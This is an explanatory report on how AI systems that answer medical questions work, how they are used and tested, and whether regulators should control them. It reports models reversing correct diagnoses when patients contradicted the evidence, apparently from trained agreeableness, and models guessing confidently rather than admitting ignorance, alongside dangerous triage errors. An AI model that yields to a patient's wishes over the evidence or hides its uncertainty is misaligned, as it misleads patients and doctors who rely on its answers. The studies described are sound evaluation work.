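# Regulating AI systems that answer medical questions: reliability, transparency and human oversight

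## Medical question-answering systems and the decisions they influence

A medical question-answering system is software that answers medical questions asked in ordinary language. Doctors and nurses use these systems at work, and the public uses them at home, mostly through general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The answers affect which drug a doctor prescribes, whether a patient takes it, and whether someone with chest pain goes to hospital. Governments already regulate drugs, pacemakers and doctors, and regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom now have to decide how far to regulate these answers.

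An ordinary medical question is whether a patient who takes warfarin can also take clarithromycin. Warfarin is a blood thinner that many people take for years to prevent clots and strokes. Clarithromycin is a common antibiotic for chest infections. Too little warfarin leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much causes bleeding. The margin between the two is narrow, so clinics track the drug's effect with a blood test, the INR, which rises as the blood clots more slowly. Clarithromycin slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so the INR can climb within days, and some patients bleed seriously.

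A doctor can choose another antibiotic, or can prescribe clarithromycin, test the INR within days and adjust the warfarin dose, so neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer by itself. Answering only "yes" is dangerous, and answering only "no" can also do harm if the patient then leaves pneumonia untreated or stops taking warfarin.

### How a system produces an answer

Nearly all current systems run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. The software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a score for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. When a user asks about taking warfarin with another drug, the model itself does not look up warfarin in a table of interactions. If its training text contained many accurate passages about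 the two drugs, the words of a bleeding warning score highly and the answer is correct.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, described the weakness of this method in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its advisers. The system produces its output by probabilistic prediction, based on relationships between words, and some of the text used to train it may be irrelevant to the medical question. The training sets are also so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them. One result is hallucination, false content that can look just like a genuine answer.

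Chance usually enters when the software picks a token. The software converts scores into probabilities with the formula p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), where s_i is the score of token i and T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that only "risky", with a score of 2, and "safe", with a score of 1, can complete the sentence "Clarithromycin with warfarin is ...". The software picks "risky" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. For an interaction this well known, a good model's scores should be much further apart. But an answer contains hundreds of tokens, and an early one influences all those after it. Near a temperature of zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, though tiny rounding differences between runs can still change which token that is when scores are nearly equal.

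Chance is only one reason a language model gives different answers to the same question. People also word the question differently. A pharmacist may type the two drug names, while a patient may write "my doctor gave me clarithromycin, that's fine with warfarin, right?" Earlier messages in the conversation also change the input, and companies replace the model every few months. The FDA paper observes that older medical AI, such as software that outlines an organ on a scan, generally gives reproducible results, but a regulator who checks one answer from a language model can't assume the next will be the same.

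Many medical products add retrieval. Before the model answers, a search engine fetches passages from a chosen library of journal articles, guidelines or drug labels, and the software adds them to the model's input. The model then answers from these passages, usually with citations. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), which maps 11,628 papers on language models in health care, describes retrieval as the standard technical response to hallucination. In the warfarin case, retrieval can give the model the current clarithromycin label and the reader a source to check. It also adds steps that can fail. The search may miss the label or fetch a passage about a different antibiotic, or the model may misreport the right passage.

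A company that sells a medical AI product often did not build the model it runs on. Medicine relies heavily on foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies adapt to particular tasks. In the literature that Bin Tareaf and colleagues mapped, models made specifically for biomedicine never exceeded 2.6% of mentions in a quarter. The same model may therefore give advice about warfarin and write computer code, and its behaviour can change when a firm outside medicine updates it.

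### Clinicians' reference tools, tools in the record, and public chatbots

A clinician types a question into a reference tool and gets a short answer with sources. The best-documented example is OpenEvidence, a US platform for health professionals, which a study in the medical journal *JAMA* examined in October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the same study, reports that 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions in total.

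A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, as the warfarin question is, and only about 14% were about diagnosis. *Nonalgorithmic* reports that the share of questions outside the asker's own specialty ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Clinicians thus often use the tool where they are least equipped to notice a mistake. The study measured use, not accuracy, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. An editorial published with it warned that a reference does not guarantee that the system interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient in question, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary for Swiss doctors.

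Other tools sit inside the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps each patient's notes, drugs and test results. They can draw on these records, so a doctor need not mention, for example, that the patient takes warfarin. Data on their use are less complete, and the clearest come from a single European university hospital. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant with retrieval that the hospital's staff built into Epic, a widely used record system. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, mainly to find information and draft documents. Users also sent in less feedback than the pilot group had, so a hospital that relies on complaints to learn about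 errors may miss some.

In the United States, the available figures mostly cover what vendors offer. Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*, reported in August that Abridge was extending its chart-connected assistant to all clinicians at its partner health systems, but this doesn't show how many of them use it. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey which found that 81% of physicians use AI, but that figure covers AI in any form and so overstates its use for question answering.

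The boundary between reference tools and record tools is also fading. In September, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) covered a new connection between Epic and OpenAI's product for clinicians. In November, OpenAI added agents that operate other healthcare software, as it announced in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. In December, OpenEvidence followed with a version that works with any health record and has no licence fee, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026).

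Public chatbots have by far the most users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Both figures are the company's own worldwide counts. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides independent evidence that health questions are common. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by American volunteers and found that one in ten was mainly about health, more than about any other subject.

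Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and 34% reported ever using chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a survey by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% reported using them for health at least once a month. Questions like the warfarin one are common. In a December 2025 Rock Health survey, summarised in EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*, 55% of those who used chatbots for health checked prescription drugs and side effects.

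Since July 2026, US users of ChatGPT have been able to connect their medical records, so a public chatbot can now hold a user's medication list. OpenAI had first tried a separate health area and found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. A rule that applied only to a chatbot's designated health area could therefore miss many health conversations.

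### From the answer to the decision

Suppose a doctor plans to prescribe clarithromycin for a chest infection to a patient who takes warfarin, and asks a reference tool whether the drugs interact. The tool wrongly answers that there is no important interaction. The doctor may already know that this is wrong, or may open the cited source and see that it doesn't match the answer. If neither happens, the prescribing software may raise an interaction alert, although doctors dismiss many of these. A pharmacist who has both drugs on file can telephone the surgery. An INR test, which measures how slowly blood clots, would reveal a rise a few days later, before the patient bled, but a doctor who believes that the drugs do not interact has no reason to order an early test.

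When a tool is built into the patient's record, the doctor might ask only which antibiotic suits this patient. The system can warn of an interaction with warfarin without being asked, provided that the chart lists the drug. If another clinic started the warfarin last week and nobody updated the list, the answer may be wrong for the patient even though it is consistent with the chart.

Now suppose the patient asks the system, on a Saturday evening, whether it is safe to take the clarithromycin that an urgent-care clinic prescribed without asking about other medicines. Neither the clinic nor the pharmacy has caught the interaction. If the system wrongly says yes and the patient takes the first tablet, the remaining safeguards are a routine INR test that may be weeks away and the patient's own ability to recognise dark stools or a nosebleed that will not stop as signs of trouble. The patient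 may also not mention the anticoagulant and ask only whether clarithromycin is safe for a cough. A system that gives a correct general answer without asking what else the patient takes has still failed this patient. Connected medical records help only in part, since OpenAI warns users that a medication may stay listed after they have stopped taking it.

In a March poll, KFF (2026) found that 58% of people who had used AI for advice on their physical health later followed up with a doctor, so about four in ten apparently did not. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours. As the company says, this serves people who have nowhere else to turn at that hour, but it also means that no professional is on hand to correct the answer.

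### Medical devices, intended use and the two stages of control

Medical device law is the main legal means of controlling such software. A medical device is a product that its maker intends for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose, and software alone can qualify. Whether the law applies depends largely on the product's intended use, which EU law calls intended purpose. This is what the maker says or shows the product is for. Device law can therefore apply to a foundation model that one company sells as a tool for choosing antibiotics, but not to the same model when another company sells it as a general assistant.

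OpenAI's executives say ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare, but a quarter of American adults use chatbots to find out what is wrong with them. Students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that a disclaimer cannot settle whether a chatbot is a medical device, because the FDA may also consider the product's design and what its maker knows about how people use it.

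Once a product counts as a device, regulators control it in two stages. Premarket control covers what the maker must do before sale, such as testing the product and, for riskier devices, getting the regulator's permission. Postmarket control covers injury reports, performance checks, corrections and recalls after sale. A premarket test might involve asking a system the warfarin question hundreds of times in different wordings, but only postmarket monitoring could reveal that a model update six months later had made the answer worse. The FDA paper favours oversight across a product's whole life because generative products may rely on models that change rapidly and often.

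### From expert systems to exam scores

In the 1970s, long before language models, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system, or program that reasons from rules written down by specialists. A doctor answered a series of questions, and MYCIN applied several hundred if-then rules to recommend drugs for serious infections. The doctor could also ask for the reason behind a question and see the relevant rule. In a blinded comparison published in *JAMA* in 1979, outside specialists rated MYCIN's treatment plans acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Even so, hospitals never used it routinely.

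The FDA issued its first policy on medical software as a draft in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The agency proposed to leave expert systems largely unregulated where a competent human could step in before the output affected a patient. It never made the draft final and withdrew it in 2005. Congress adopted a similar idea in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The exemption applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Congress had in mind programs whose reasoning a doctor could follow, as with MYCIN's rules. OpenAI notes that the law predates today's AI and that it remains unclear how AI services can qualify for the exemption.

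Language models were first applied to medicine through exam questions. MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, appeared in 2020, and the best program its creators tried got about 37% of the US questions right. A Google model reached 67.6% in December 2022. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that an OpenEvidence model achieved the first perfect score in September 2026. But an exam question supplies every necessary fact and a short list of options, whereas a patient asking a question at home may leave out relevant facts, such as that they take warfarin.

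## What tests show about the reliability of medical answers

Language models now answer nearly all medical exam questions correctly, but they do much worse in tests that resemble a patient asking for help at home. An accuracy figure means little unless readers know who asked the question, what facts the model received and how the researchers scored the answer.

### When members of the public use a chatbot

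The most direct evidence on ordinary users comes from a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to play patients in ten scenarios written by three doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. An action counted as correct if it matched the three doctors' unanimous choice, and a condition did if it was on a list drawn up by four other doctors.

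The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups used language models. One had GPT-4o, another had Llama 3, and the third had Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. For people using the same models, these figures were below 34.5% and 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

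In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because users left out facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, users began 16 with an incomplete description and added symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, many users left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%, so users had barely separated the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

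The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Poor communication explains most of the failure to name conditions, but less of the failure to choose the right action. When given all the facts, the models still chose the right action only 56% of the time, so they would have misled many users even with perfect communication.

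Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, while real people's results varied much more.

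The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache may describe it better than someone working from a script, or fear may make them describe it worse. The data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether their users would benefit.

### Urgency advice from ChatGPT Health

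*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's product for health questions in January 2026, the month it launched. The team, at Mount Sinai in New York, used written cases and no real users. They wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with measurements such as blood tests. They presented each of the 60 scenarios in 16 contexts, changing the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as lack of insurance, which produced 960 responses. Three doctors decided the right level of urgency for each scenario: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

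ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. This result made the news, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes it as more than half of the cases that required emergency care. The study's supplement shows that the figure comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, those with the emergency department as their single correct answer. Two were versions of an asthma attack and two were versions of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Each of the four was tested in 16 contexts, giving 64 responses, of which 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33.

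Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The 52% is therefore mostly a finding about one asthma patient, whose case was repeated with small changes, and is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

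That asthma case is still worrying. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler had brought only partial relief. In the version with measurements, oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was raised, which can mean that breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health identified the attack as persistent but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

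The opposite error, over-triage, was also common. When a patient needed only to stay at home, 65% of responses recommended a doctor's appointment, rising to 95% when the scenario contained no measurements. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), none of these patients was advised to go to the emergency room. The over-triage would therefore lead to unnecessary appointments.

Details that should not have mattered sometimes changed ChatGPT Health's responses. In one scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis alert in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained laboratory results and vital signs. In borderline cases, recommendations shifted 13.3% of the time when the message included a remark that played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% without it. Race and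 gender had no statistically significant effect, though this doesn't rule out a small one.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". OpenAI also argued that a previous study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The objection about realism has some merit, because the researchers told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

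### How the answer format changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this objection in two experiments. The first used their own scenarios. When the models had to choose a lettered option for asthma, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in four of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When these three models could answer in their own words, they recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

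In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded from this experiment that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They then ran a stricter experiment and withdrew the general claim. They took Mount Sinai's own 60 scenarios, had a doctor check versions rewritten in a patient's words, and gave them to six models in four formats. Two AI judges assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels of urgency.

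| Format | Correct urgency, all 60 scenarios | Under-triage, four emergency scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Mount Sinai's wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free answers scored worse. The 50% in the third row happens to be close to Mount Sinai's 52%, but every answer counted as a miss in that row advised the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges had been told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so they marked the advice as not urgent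 enough. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers rated 20 of them safe.

About 60% of all the free answers made the urgency depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. The patient could not respond in either the Mount Sinai test or the reply, so neither shows what advice the patient would have received by the end of a conversation.

The format clearly explains part of the 52%, but it doesn't show that the systems are reliable. In the asthma scenario without measurements, the six models mostly recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in every format. The reviewing doctor did not consider the emergency department the only defensible answer, so the dispute is partly about which answers should count as correct. Conditional advice also depends on the reader following it correctly, and the Oxford participants often failed to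 use good advice from the conversation when they made their decision. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models through the developers' interfaces, not ChatGPT Health itself. On the basic version of the 60 scenarios, however, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% in Mount Sinai's data, close to the six models' 81.8%.

Another test added a short instruction telling the models to reason like a clinician and to separate how serious a condition may be from how soon someone must see the patient. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90%, the highest score in the paper. This was a single run, but it suggests that a company can noticeably change a product's advice without changing the model.

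### Stronger results on difficult cases and in clinics

The most impressive results are in diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, which the company tested in a study published in *Science* in October. Park's Korean-language *Microsoft Unveils Medical Diagnosis Tool MAI-DxO* (2026) says the system works like a panel of AI doctors that propose, debate and check diagnoses. In a simulated case, it asks questions and orders tests, weighing each test's expected value against its cost, before settling on a diagnosis.

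Microsoft tested its MAI-DxO system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it made the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Generalist physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison favors the system somewhat, since hospitals normally give cases like these to specialists or teams rather than to one generalist. The journal also selects cases because they are unusual, so a score of 22% doesn't mean that doctors misdiagnose most of their patients. A simulated case supplies an accurate answer to every question, which a frightened patient may not. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen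 to patients. Microsoft has begun a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Doctors at that hospital and at Harvard had already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on 76 real emergency cases. Two senior physicians also diagnosed the cases, and two others judged all the answers without knowing which came from the model (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors across a series of experiments.

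Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, accept these results but doubt that they apply to patients who come to a chatbot directly. Several of them work for Atman Labs, a company with its own interest in medical AI. They point out that the model in the emergency study read notes written by clinicians, who had already decided which facts mattered. Although the model did better overall, it did not include significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

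Some favourable results cover only selected patients or cases. AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients, but only after clinic staff had established that none needed emergency care. In a study of 1,094 encounters with an autonomous primary care system, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 96.3% of the time. That figure excludes cases in which the system was not confident enough, where agreement was 87.0%. A system that passes uncertain cases to a doctor may well be a good product, but its score doesn't measure how well it handles those cases.

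Evidence from routine care is scarcer, and the best known comes from Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that checks the record during the visit and alerts them to likely errors. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI took part in the study, and a drop in recorded errors does not prove that patients recovered better.

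Other Kenyan results are more mixed. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a prospective study in sixteen primary care clinics where AI advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. Yet 7.8% of encounters contained an actively harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug, and clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those encounters. Follow-up found no resulting injury. Both sets of results can be true, because a tool can prevent many ordinary errors and still introduce a few dangerous ones that an average error rate would not reveal.

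### What exam questions measure

Exam accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly. It is inexpensive to measure and easy to repeat. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues gave a range of models all 1,273 questions in MedQA's US test set (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.86% right, even at a low reasoning setting and without internet access.

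Exam questions supply facts that a patient may leave out. They are also public, so models may have seen them in training, as Freyer and colleagues acknowledge. The leading models now make so few errors that the exam hardly distinguishes them, and those errors could matter more than the average score. A regulator can't tell from the total score whether the missed questions concern rare syndromes or common drug interactions.

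### What clinicians' scoring rubrics measure

Free-text answers have no single correct option, as multiple-choice questions do, but researchers can score them with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total points earned divided by the maximum possible.

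Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question gives 10 points for warning about bleeding, 6 for telling the patient to call a pharmacist before taking the first tablet and 4 for listing signs of bleeding. It subtracts 8 for advising the patient to stop warfarin. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also tells the patient to stop warfarin scores (20 − 8) / 20, or 60%. An answer that only warns about bleeding and lists the signs scores 70%. This ranking seems sensible, but it depends on the points the doctors chose. If the penalty were 4 points, the more dangerous answer would score 80% and rank higher.

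Rubrics can also miss errors that their writers did not foresee, and the AI judge can misread an answer. Rubric scores do not measure whether a patient would understand the advice or act on it.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models against published medical guidelines. It turned each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines into a conversation. The models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations when a conversation contained them. But when they had to continue the conversation themselves, their answers followed the recommendation in only 22% to 63% of cases. GPT-5 performed best. The models could name the guideline a recommendation came from in at most 30% of cases, which is a problem for readers who want to check the source.

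An AI judge scored these answers too. Fifty-six clinicians checked the procedure and agreed substantially with the judge. A guideline also isn't always right for a particular patient, so some answers that departed from it may have been reasonable.

### What consistency tests measure

A consistency test presents the same case in different ways and counts how often the answer changes. For *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) wrote 240 cases and gave seven models a clean and a messier version of each. The messier versions included irrelevant detail, emotional language, events out of order or a patient who contradicted the test results. The researchers then calculated a flip rate, the share of a model's correct judgments on the clean versions that it reversed on the messier ones.

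The models performed almost identically on clean cases. When patients contradicted the evidence, GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgments and DeepSeek 6%. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. Shen and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes these reversals, but they did not test this. When judging which problem was most urgent, the four larger models each reversed only about 5% of their correct judgments.

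A small model reversed 27% of its correct judgments when patients contradicted the evidence, and a version of it trained further on medical text reversed half. This comparison covered only one pair of models, so the result may not hold for others, but it is a reason not to assume that a specialised medical model is safer.

A low flip rate can also mislead, so consistency is worth measuring only alongside accuracy. One heavily compressed model rarely changed its answer, but it also extracted very little of the relevant information from the messy accounts. A system that told every patient to rest at home would have a flip rate of zero, even though some would need treatment.

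### What calibration measures

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. In a perfectly calibrated system, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. They may also calculate the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is correct and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes make the score much worse.

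Freyer and colleagues measured the calibration of 13 "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. When one model, JEV, gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, the average probability was 98.2%, and 98.3% of these answers were correct. For another, Solar Decide, the average was 97.9%, but only 89.2% were correct. A doctor could not have told from these probabilities that Solar Decide's answers were less reliable.

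Chatbots usually express confidence in words, which makes calibration harder to measure. Their caution doesn't reliably increase when facts are missing. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut the available information to 20%. The share of answers indicating that the model could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, using a non-medical test called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5,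 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates are easy to misread because they cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving about six wrong answers. Another answers 60 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest, giving about four wrong answers but leaving 36 questions unanswered. Which model is safer depends on what users do when they get no answer. The figures show that leading models differ greatly in how often they guess rather than decline to answer, and that the most capable are not necessarily the most cautious. The ranking could be different for medical questions.

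### Which results newer models have overtaken

Few medical tests have yet covered models from the second half of 2026. Freyer and colleagues' exam results are the clearest, and they make older exam scores obsolete. The claim that language models lack the knowledge to pass a medical exam is out of date. Tan and colleagues' guideline results are also ageing. The newest model they tested came out in August 2025, so their finding that models followed only 63% of recommendations may not hold for current models.

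Mount Sinai's 52% figure does not apply to current products either. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a smaller version of GPT-5 at the time, and OpenAI kept changing the product before its wide release in July. Stronger models have done better on part of the test. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked for answers as a single letter, all six models they tested recommended the emergency department for every ketoacidosis patient, whereas ChatGPT Health had under-triaged five of 32.

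The Oxford percentages come from even older models, but exam scores cannot overturn the main finding. Those models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, yet their users did no better than people with a search engine. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment with real people to show that this helps.

Studies of AI medical answers tend to test old models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the newest model named in a study had been released, on average, about four months before the study's publication in early 2023, and 18 months before in the second quarter of 2026. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, and half did not specify the version precisely enough to identify the system tested. Only nine of 835 papers on medical question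 answering used a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

Careful research does not have to involve this delay. Among studies of model families still under development, randomised trials lagged no further behind than other designs, although this group included only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the newest available model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model partway through.

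## Arguments for and against special rules

The tests show that some answers are dangerous, but that doesn't settle whether governments should write special rules for these systems. People might get worse advice elsewhere, and a rule can remove good answers along with bad ones. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes two camps. One holds that device rules slow progress, raise costs and put developers at a disadvantage against rivals in less regulated countries. The other considers medical language models too unpredictable at present for any role in medical decisions.

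### The case for rules

A patient who takes warfarin and asks whether clarithromycin is safe usually can't check the answer. Martin and Peile, the two students who argue in the Petrie-Flom Center essay that chatbots are legally devices, think that giving a chatbot access to medical records makes this problem worse. The health website WebMD shows every reader the same page, whereas a chatbot's answer looks like medical knowledge applied to the particular patient. Martin and Peile expect poorer users to suffer most, because someone who can't easily pay for a doctor has a financial reason to believe a false all-clear.

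Tyler Tone of FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026) that people can weigh advice and ignore it, whereas a driver is helpless when an accelerator is faulty.

That is true of a lot of advice, but Tone's main example is a poor fit. In 1988 two people picked and ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* described as edible, and both needed liver transplants. They sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher because it feared that liability would scare authors away from useful subjects. Even careful reading would not have revealed the book's mistake. The court accepted the risk of such injuries to keep publishing open, so its ruling doesn't show that readers can protect themselves.

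The second argument is that a flaw in a popular product can recur in millions of conversations, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert examined a blood pressure app that had an estimated 5 million downloads and included a chatbot called "AI Doctor". They posed as a user with chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, symptoms that can mean a blood clot in the lungs. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. It ran on GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, and nobody knows how many of the app's users asked it anything serious. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, quotes a related worry from Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, that badly designed systems will amplify the biases of past medical research.

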